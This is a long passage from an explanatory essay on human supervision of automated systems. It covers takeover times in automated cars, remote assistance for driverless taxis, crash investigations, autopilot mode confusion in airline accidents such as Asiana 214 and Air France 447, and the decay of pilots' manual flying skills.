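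The extra work operators gave themselves had mixed effects. Busier operators found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles lost track of moving targets more often, apparently because each new instruction interrupted the automatic tracking. People who want something to do may therefore interfere with a machine that is working well. A follow-up study with two four-hour sessions, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), found that alerts could help operators who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could stay focused.

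### When the car asks for advice

In driverless taxis, a person often advises the software, which reverses the usual arrangement. Suppose a taxi stops behind a lorry and its software can't determine whether the lorry is parked or waiting in traffic. The software sends video and a question to an operations centre, where a person answers that the lorry is parked or suggests a path around it. The software weighs this response against its sensor readings and keeps control of the steering and brakes. Companies call this remote assistance, and the American driverless-taxi company Waymo uses it.

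The assistant doesn't have to watch an uneventful journey for hours, as drivers do when they supervise a car from inside it. If she fails to answer, the taxi stays where it is, which causes delay and may block the road but doesn't send the car into danger. However, this arrangement depends on the software detecting when it needs help. If it classifies a closed road as open with high confidence, it sends no question and the assistant never sees the problem. The assistant can also give a wrong answer about a street she has seen for only a few seconds, and the software may follow it, just as people often follow wrong advice from automated systems.

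In remote driving, the person operates the steering and brakes over a data link, which is much closer to a takeover. She has to understand the traffic before she can drive safely, and she has to give one car her full attention. Delay is also dangerous, because at 50 kilometres an hour, a half-second delay between the camera and the brakes means the car travels about seven metres further before it begins to slow. If the connection fails, the car must be able to stop safely by itself.

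One assistant can serve many taxis because each needs her only occasionally, but waiting times rise steeply as she gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, with requests arriving at random and varying in length, the average wait before she starts on a request is

wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × average time per request

where ρ is the share of her time that requests take up. Suppose each taxi asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. With 30 taxis she is busy half the time, and a taxi waits one minute on average. With 54 she is busy 90 percent of the time, and the average wait is nine minutes.

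A team that shares one queue would do better, but the model also assumes that one taxi's request doesn't make another's more likely. A power cut that put out traffic lights across a city could make hundreds of taxis request help within minutes. If the company had only enough assistants for an ordinary hour, many of those taxis would block traffic at junctions until someone answered.

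## How well do drivers take over from an automated car?

If the driver of a car that steers itself fails to act, the car keeps moving, perhaps at motorway speed, whereas a taxi whose remote assistant fails to answer stays where it is. Car makers have designed two jobs for that driver, and they call for different abilities.

With partial automation, the car steers, controls its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road all the time and notice anything the car can't handle, which may happen without warning. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but they must still watch the road.

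With conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or watch a film. When the software reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has a few seconds to take control. Mercedes-Benz has sold such a system in Germany since 2022. Engineers call this design Level 3, and the one in which the driver must watch the road Level 2. This scale for cars is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

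Partial and conditional automation are both forms of takeover mode, because the car keeps going if the driver does nothing. Partial automation requires vigilance, since the driver must spot a rare failure after hours without a problem. Conditional automation lets her stop watching the road, but she must be able to return her attention to it quickly. Like remote assistance, conditional automation depends on the software detecting when it needs help.

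### Forty minutes of watching

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether drivers can stay as vigilant as partial automation requires in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching for hazards that the car could not detect. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and rated the task as demanding and stressful.

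Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study by the same researchers with 60 licensed drivers. The simulated car drove itself along a straight road in fog at about 97 kilometres an hour. Every two or four seconds it passed another car waiting at a junction, which was visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 of the waiting cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button when she saw one. Detection fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive, depending on how often cars appeared and whether drivers could predict which side they would be on. Most of the decline came after the first ten minutes.

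False alarms fell too, so drivers had become more reluctant to report a hazard. But they had also become worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. The reluctance may have come from the practice drive, where dangerous cars were about twice as common, but that can't explain why drivers became worse at telling the cars apart.

The researchers concluded that watching had exhausted the drivers, because detection was worse when cars came faster or from an unpredictable side. If so, performance should also have fallen faster over time in these harder conditions, but it did not do so significantly. The task was also unlike most driving, because drivers had to judge the position of a new car every two seconds for 40 minutes. The experiment also had no group that drove by hand.

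*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, compares supervising the automation with driving by hand. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later when supervising, and came closer in time to a collision. When driving by hand, most responded to a hazard before it became urgent. A driver who is already slowing down for a pedestrian near the kerb has less to do if the pedestrian steps out.

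### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

A driver can also watch the road, see the danger and still do nothing. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each sat at the wheel of an automated car that followed another car almost perfectly for half an hour, mostly at 70 kilometres an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

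In the first experiment, 30 drivers knew they should supervise the car but got no reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once. The longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the next two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. The 76 drivers received written instructions or classroom training on what the car could not do, and reminders if they looked away for too long. Sixty of them were told explicitly in training that the car did not detect objects on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

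Half of the trained drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without reminders, so holding the wheel gave no visible protection. Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. In these two experiments, drivers who crashed rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash.

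The Berlin students in the life-support experiment looked at readings without taking in what they showed, but Victor and colleagues think their drivers took in the obstacle and wrongly predicted what the car would do. After half an hour in which the car braked and steered smoothly behind another vehicle, drivers would naturally expect it to avoid a rubbish bag as well. They had been told otherwise in a training session a few days earlier, but their own experience of the car was more recent and more vivid.

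Inattention still contributed. In the last five seconds, 6 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not. The crash rate can't be applied to public roads, because the track had no other traffic, a researcher sat in the car as a safety driver, and hitting a bag or a balloon does little harm. Some drivers said they had guessed that a collision would not be dangerous. The experiment does show that a camera can confirm where a driver is looking without revealing whether she intends to act.

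### From the signal to the steering wheel

A conditionally automated car issues a takeover request when the driver must act, so she doesn't have to predict what the car will miss. Suppose she is reading a message on her phone when the car detects a crash blocking its lane. She has to notice the request, look up at the road, put down the phone and grasp the wheel, understand what is happening, and then brake or steer. These steps overlap, so she may be reaching for the wheel while her eyes are still moving to the road.

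A driver usually has her hands on the wheel before she understands the situation. Grasping the wheel is a reflex-like movement that is much the same every time, and she can begin it as soon as she hears the takeover signal. The time she needs to understand the situation varies more, because she must find the obstacle, judge how fast she is approaching it, and check whether the next lane is free. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites studies in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly changed from one scenario to another.

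Researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. This is a better measure than the time until the driver's hands are on the wheel, but it doesn't prove that the driver has understood the situation. A startled driver can brake hard before checking what is behind the car.

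*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports on 466 simulated takeovers in which drivers had seven seconds' warning. The results suggest that the speed and quality of a takeover depend on partly different things. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what drivers felt able to do and what the situation demanded.

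The type of hazard also affects how quickly drivers take over. In a simulator experiment by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), *When Context Dominates*, drivers took longer to take over, and their times varied more, when a pedestrian was moving than when a crashed vehicle blocked the road. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task made less difference than the type of hazard. Drivers have to predict where a pedestrian will go, which they don't have to do with a stationary vehicle.

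### How long do takeovers take?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Most were fairly close together, with a long tail of slower ones.

The shortest and longest takeover times come from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake after seeing a red stop sign. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore reflects how soon people think they need to act as well as how fast they can. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones.

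Comparisons within the same experiments show what else makes a difference:

| Comparison | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device or not | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, or alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device, or no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| More time available, or less | 1.35 seconds slower |
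| Second takeover, or first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request with sound, or visual only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, also found in older experiments that requests worked best when they did not rely on sight alone. A driver looking at her phone may miss a light on the dashboard but will hear a chime or feel her seat vibrate.

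Drivers in real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, and someone watching a film will need longer.

### Why the average misleads

The average takeover time doesn't show the drivers most likely to crash, because collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*). The 520 figures are also averages for whole groups, so some individuals took much longer.

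In one experiment in the 2026 review, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times with a long slow tail, half of them would respond within about 4.0 seconds, but about one in 12 would need more than seven seconds and about one in 80 more than ten. These drivers faced no urgent danger, so some may have taken their time. Still, a car maker that allowed only the average time would leave many drivers without enough.

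Experiments may also make drivers look better prepared than they would be on the road. Liang, Kästle and colleagues studied 466 takeovers. Each driver went through nine sessions, and the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session. An owner of a conditionally automated car might get her first urgent request after an hour of reading, or after months without one. First takeovers, which took an extra second, may therefore be closer to real use than practised ones. A driver who never responds is worse than a slow one, but has no takeover time to include in an average.

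Liang and colleagues report that drivers given very little time to take over tend to respond quickly but overreact. In one experiment they cite, drivers responded in 2.1 seconds on average when they had five seconds to take over, and in 2.9 seconds when they had seven. Even with seven seconds, they had little awareness of the situation. A takeover request can also come too early, because a driver who sees no danger may think it is a false alarm and ignore it.

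### The ten-second rule

Researchers most often test a seven-second warning, but recommendations from the experiments in the 2026 review range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the drivers and the standard of success. The average recommendation is 8.65 seconds, with 2.65 seconds for the driver's first deliberate input and another 6.00 seconds before the car reaches the hazard. Drivers need most of this time after taking control, to steady the car and carry out the manoeuvre.

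The main international rule for conditional automation is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorways. After a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, but it may begin at once if it has a severe fault. If the software can predict the end of its route or another limit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond.

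Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and slightly more than the average recommendation. Most drivers should be able to steer or brake in that time. For those who can't, the car's fallback is to stop, but a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

The ten seconds also don't help when a hazard appears suddenly. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. If a lorry sheds its load 80 metres ahead, a driver who is reading a book can't respond in time. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. Bainbridge had reached the same conclusion about sudden failures in industrial plants.

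Partial automation gives the driver no ten-second warning, because she is supposed to notice the failure herself. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond when automated steering fails without warning. Response times varied with the severity of the failure and how mentally busy the driver was. Their model, based on these results, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures, largely because of the variation within and between drivers.

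### Crashes into stationary vehicles

Failures similar to some of those in the experiments have also happened on public roads. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise switched on. The NTSB is the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

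On 24 February, a Ford Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. According to the NTSB's page on the crash, a witness had changed lanes to avoid the Honda and then saw the collision in her mirror, so at least one driver had seen the car in time to avoid it. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the car's navigation system, and attributed this to overreliance on the automation.

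Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car on a motorway in Philadelphia, and two people died. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and driving about 43 kilometres an hour over the limit in a work zone. It again cited overreliance on the automation, and criticised Ford for a design that allowed such a speed. A drunk driver might well have crashed in an ordinary car too, so this case is weaker evidence about vigilance than the San Antonio crash.

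In both crashes, neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away (CNN, 2026), though each was supposed to compensate for the other's mistakes.

Similar crashes have continued with other systems. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, over five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described federal records that list one of Tesla's driving systems as engaged in three more fatal crashes. The records are partly blacked out, which limits what outsiders can learn about the causes.

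A report that an assistance system was engaged does not show that the driver had stopped paying attention. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by accelerating (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). In other crashes, drivers may have been mistaken about whether the system was on.

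### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Insurers can make a broader comparison than crash investigators because they have records for many similar cars with and without a given feature. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevented.

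These data are also limited because they show whether a car had the system, but not whether the driver was using it at the time of the crash. Any benefit or harm on motorways could be hidden by the many crashes on streets where nobody switches the system on. The cars also dated from the 2010s, so the results are weak evidence about newer hands-free systems. The results still count against the idea that partial automation has brought a large and obvious improvement in safety.

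### What a camera can and can't detect

Car makers hope to keep drivers attentive with a camera that follows their eyes and head. If a driver looks away too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm and may eventually slow down. Older systems only check for pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at her phone.

Victor and colleagues found that reminders change where drivers look. In their second experiment, with reminders and fuller instructions, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of 30 drivers in the first. But a researcher in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by hand. An automatic system may do worse, especially in poor light or if something hides the driver's eyes.

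The Ford crashes suggest that driver monitoring can perform much worse. According to Collision Repair Mag, the NTSB found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" and had missed glances away from the road. The NTSB called for monitoring that detects distraction better, and for federal performance standards. Other carmakers' systems have similar problems. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and judged 11 poor and only one acceptable.

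Better driver-monitoring cameras could prevent a crash like the one in San Antonio, if distraction was the cause. They would have helped less with the drivers on Volvo's test track who looked at the obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it. Drivers can also learn to look up often enough to avoid setting off the alarm without thinking about what they see.

### When the driver keeps driving

A collision warning works in advisory mode. The driver steers and brakes as usual while a radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. If the gap closes too fast, an alarm sounds, but the car doesn't brake unless the driver does. She has much less control and awareness to regain than someone who has spent an hour reading in an automated car, because her hands are already on the wheel, her foot is near the pedals, and she has been following the traffic, though she may have looked away for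 two seconds.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crash rates for American cars with and without these features. Cars with collision warnings alone had 27 percent fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. This figure is based on actual crashes, so it already includes any caused by drivers who assumed the road was clear because the warning system was silent.

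Cars that could also brake automatically had 50 percent fewer of these crashes. Under the inaction test, automatic emergency braking belongs to takeover mode, because the car brakes even if the driver does nothing. The larger benefit comes from having the driver keep driving while the car intervenes when she fails, so it can't come from leaving the final action to a person. If the automatic brakes don't activate, she is no worse prepared than in a car without them, provided that she hasn't begun to rely on them.

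Engineers have proposed extending this arrangement to steering. The person would drive while a camera tracked her eyes, and the car would take control only while she was distracted. The car would then do the prolonged monitoring for rare lapses, a task people do badly. The design would still depend on the camera recognising distraction, which Ford's camera failed to do in both fatal crashes.

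## Why do operators lose track of what the automation is doing?

If a car took control whenever its driver looked away and gave it back when she looked up, control might switch between them many times an hour. If she missed a switch, she could believe the car was steering when nobody was. Airline pilots have faced this kind of mode confusion for decades because their autopilots have many modes and can switch between them without a command.

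*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that a mode error requires both a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes and a person who has lost track of the current mode. A doorbell can't cause a mode error, because pressing it always rings the bell.

### One number, two descents

Pilots of the early Airbus A320 used the same display to set either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that the two values sound quite different when pilots say them aloud but look almost the same on such a display.

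In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to Gawron, the evidence suggests that the crew had inadvertently selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would be about 820 feet per minute, a quarter as fast.

Two other A320 crews had already confused these modes. In 1988, one almost landed three miles short of Gatwick. In 1990, another descended well below the proper path near San Diego before noticing the error. Three crews made the same mistake in under four years, so individual carelessness is a poor explanation.

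Pilots can also change the mode without meaning to. In 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in a mode called open descent, which idles the engines and maintains speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could select this mode by pulling a knob, but the autopilot also entered it if they chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one previously set. Sarter and Woods partly blame this indirect route for the accident. A pilot who thinks he has only changed a number has no reason to check the mode. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

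An autopilot may switch modes without any action from the pilot, either when it reaches a target altitude or to keep the speed within safe limits. The cockpit display then shows a new abbreviation. A pilot who reads it correctly still has to remember what that mode does with the engines, what its target altitude is and what will end it.

### What airline pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly most of a route by itself. Pilots can type in the whole route, or turn knobs to set a single heading, speed or altitude. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude.

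They first asked 887 pilots at one airline to describe occasions when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. In 28 reports, the surprise was a mode change the pilot had not commanded. Most of these involved a climb or descent so steep that the airspeed left its target range. The autopilot then stopped holding the vertical speed the pilot had set, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically.

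In another case, a crew reached the point where the descent should have begun, but the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but they had not entered the new altitude in the computer. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to catch up, and the aircraft reached its maximum speed.

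The survey can't show how common such surprises are, since 85 percent of the pilots didn't reply and the others could report only what they had noticed. Sarter and Woods therefore watched ten crews in training, then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen of the pilots tested had flown the 737-300 on airline routes, and six were finishing their training. Each flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor in the other seat, while the researchers introduced problems and asked questions.

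Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse on unusual ones:

| Task | Pilots who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Say how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 of 20 |
| Predict both main throttle messages during takeoff | 5 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 |

To abandon the takeoff, a pilot must pull the thrust levers back and also disconnect the automatic throttle, because below 64 knots the levers otherwise move forward again. Three pilots could explain this when questioned afterwards but had not applied this knowledge when they needed it. Seven pilots did not know how to leave the approach mode, which they might need to do immediately to avoid another aircraft.

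During the final descent, the researchers also switched off the simulated radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway, and the guidance symbols vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time them precisely, but the result suggests that removing a symbol is a poor way to warn pilots.

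Experience helped pilots avoid some errors. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots treated the computer like a colleague, who would understand that they wanted to fly to the new altitude.

The simulator results may exaggerate the danger. The pilots only described how they would abandon the takeoff, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. In a real cockpit, the other pilot might also notice a mistake. But even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge, apparently because ordinary flights rarely reveal those gaps. A pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes without learning how the others behave.

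### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying it had almost 10,000 hours of experience but was still training on the 777, and the captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor. The radio beam that guides the descent was out of service, so the pilots had to judge much of the approach themselves, and the aircraft was too high.

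The 777 has an autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control engine power. It also has a "wake-up" function, which normally switches the autothrottle on if the aircraft becomes too slow. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, and Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, describe how the pilot's expectations departed from what the automation did:

| Pilot's action or belief | What he expected | What happened |
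|---|---|---|
| Selected "flight level change" | Less power and a faster descent | The aircraft began to climb |
| Switched off the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | The autothrottle would resume control of the speed | The autothrottle went into HOLD and left the levers at idle |
| Relied on wake-up | The autothrottle would add power if the speed fell too low | HOLD prevented wake-up |

The aircraft climbed because flight level change takes it to the selected altitude, and it was below that altitude. Less than a minute earlier, the pilot had selected 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. HOLD then left the engine power wherever he put it. If he had disconnected the autothrottle altogether, wake-up could still have switched it back on. The word HOLD appeared in green in front of both captains, but neither they nor the third pilot in the cockpit noticed it.

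The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident when they turned off one of the two flight directors, which display guidance for the pilot to follow. But the two were never off at the same time. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), turning both off together would have made the autothrottle hold the correct approach speed of 137 knots (254 kilometres an hour).

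The speed fell through 137 knots at about 500 feet and kept falling. Cox reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that nobody pushed the levers forward for another 28 seconds. By then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away. It struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

Cox, who worked on the investigation, writes that the automation "worked exactly as designed". Many other 777 pilots didn't know that HOLD could prevent wake-up. Boeing's manual was unclear about this, and the airline's simulator training demonstrated wake-up without showing this exception. One instructor had run into the exception several times and warned his students, including the pilot in the accident, but the airline did not change its manuals. American and European regulators had also warned Boeing about the problem, according to the broadcaster KQED. The NTSB recommended a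 simpler design and better training.

The pilots' misunderstanding of the autothrottle only partly explains the crash, because the runway was in view, the instruments showed the falling speed, and either captain could have added power by hand. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* also cites fatigue, a heavy workload, inadequate training in visual approaches and poor supervision by the instructor. William Bramble, one of the investigators, argued that the pilots paid more attention to other things because they thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Mode confusion can therefore cause complacency, because a person has little reason to check a task that she thinks a machine is doing.

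### Air France 447

Asiana's crew thought the automation was still controlling the speed. On Air France 447, the crew knew that the autopilot had stopped, but they had to work out what was wrong with the aircraft and which parts of its automation still worked.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying across the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet while the captain was on his break.

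An A330 normally prevents its pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. But the loss of reliable speed data had also put the flight controls into a mode without that protection. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped because the measured speed had become too low for the computers to accept as valid. It returned when he lowered the nose, which made the right response to a stall seem like a mistake.

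The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Nobody can establish whether the pilot was relying on the missing protection. Shock and a lack of practice in flying by hand at that altitude could also explain what he did. But he had to work out what both the automation and the aircraft were doing, with no warning and almost no time.

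### What the accident tally can't show

In her 2024 review of the 26 accidents and incidents on Gawron's list, Endsley found a loss of awareness in 58 percent, confusion about the automation in 27 percent, and mode errors, in which someone accidentally selected the wrong mode or disengaged the system, in 38 percent. The categories overlap, since a pilot who is confused about the automation may also select the wrong mode and lose track of the aircraft.

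The list is a selection, so these percentages aren't accident rates. All but two of the 26 cases date from 1996 or earlier, and Air France 447 isn't among them.

By contrast, a 1996 review by a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration found a lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent of the reports it analysed, though 28 percent involved incorrect settings. The team thought the 6 percent figure might be too low, because people find it hard to report something they were unaware of.

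### Drivers who misjudge the car

Drivers can misunderstand what a system does before they use it. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five partial automation systems and asked what would be safe to do while using them. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Most of the drivers had probably never used the systems, so the survey shows what the names suggest more than what owners believe.

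The Institute also showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes dashboard with its driver assistance in use. Many people without training could not tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in the centre of its lane. Even those who had learned the symbols often couldn't explain why the lane centring had stopped. Watching a video is easier than driving in traffic, so drivers might miss more of these changes on the road.

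In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone while keeping his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction and killed a young woman beside the road. He later testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Like the Asiana pilot, he had overridden part of the automation and still expected it to protect him. The drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track made a simpler mistake, since they knew the system was on but misjudged what it covered.

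### Advising, acting and switching between them

In takeover mode, the operator has to know which tasks the machine is doing, because she must do the rest. Purely advisory systems avoid much of this problem. If the reactor's computer can only recommend actions, the operator may misunderstand its advice, but she knows it hasn't cut the feed itself.

The separation disappears when the same system both advises and acts. A flight director is an advisory device because it displays guidance that the pilot can follow or ignore. But on Asiana 214, the position of the two flight director switches determined whether the autothrottle would control the speed. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that Boeing's manuals for flight crews did not mention this connection.

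Sarter and Woods considered a remedy called management by consent, in which every person and machine on the team would have to agree to each input before it took effect. This would help everyone keep track of the automation. But Sarter and Woods doubted that it made sense to add so many checks to a system meant to reduce the crew's work.

Their studies also support the claim that a system with several autonomy settings has the same problem. Pilots had more trouble moving between intermediate levels of automation, which they did most often during busy climbs and descents, than switching from automatic to manual flight. Mixing approval with veto is especially risky, because silence blocks an action under approval but allows it under veto. If an operator can choose among approval, veto and automatic action for each of four kinds of task, there are 81 possible arrangements to keep track of. AI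 coding agents with separate permissions for different actions have a similar structure.

But having several settings doesn't always cause confusion. In the simulator, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose the simpler panel controls for a task soon after takeoff, when they had little time to type. At 29,000 feet, 11 of them used the more automated method for a descent. They seemed to benefit from having a choice. The panel modes also generally changed only when the pilot gave a command. Sarter and Woods did not compare a system that had one setting with an otherwise identical system that had several, so their results can't show how much risk each extra setting adds.

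The risk probably depends more on how the settings change than on how many there are. If the reactor's computer stays in approval mode until the operator turns a key to select veto mode, she could forget that she had turned it or miss a change by the previous shift, but the computer could not change the setting itself. If the computer switched to veto mode whenever several alarms sounded at once, her silence would start to count as permission just when she was too busy to notice the change.

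## Do people lose the skills they need to step in?

An operator who knows which mode the automation is in may still be unable to take over from it. Her skill may have decayed because she hasn't had to tell a failing pump from a broken sensor for years. She may never have learned the skill, because the computer was already making the diagnosis when the plant hired her. Or she may still have the skill but not know the current state of the plant, such as how the temperature has been changing, because she has been doing something else.

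Operators who haven't been following what a system is doing lack situation awareness, which is different from losing skill. A few minutes with the instruments or a good briefing can restore awareness, whereas a decayed skill needs practice and a skill never learned needs training. Any of these three problems could explain a poor response to a sudden machine failure. Researchers who want to measure skill therefore have people do the task by hand from the start, so that they have time to understand the situation.

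### What airline pilots forget

Most of this research concerns airline pilots, who learn to fly by hand and then leave most of the flying to computers. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas.

A 1971 experiment suggested that pilots forget some skills much sooner than others. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations.

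Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of using automation have a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

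The pilots had nevertheless kept their handling skills fairly well. While arriving at the airport with full automation, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases, and more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one. Without the autopilot and flight director, there were 7 speed deviations and 5 altitude deviations. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

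The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All but one could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. The pilots typically went wrong by not checking the chart, working out the aircraft's position and preparing for the next step, all of which the computer normally makes unnecessary.

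Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three of them:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter wrong | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

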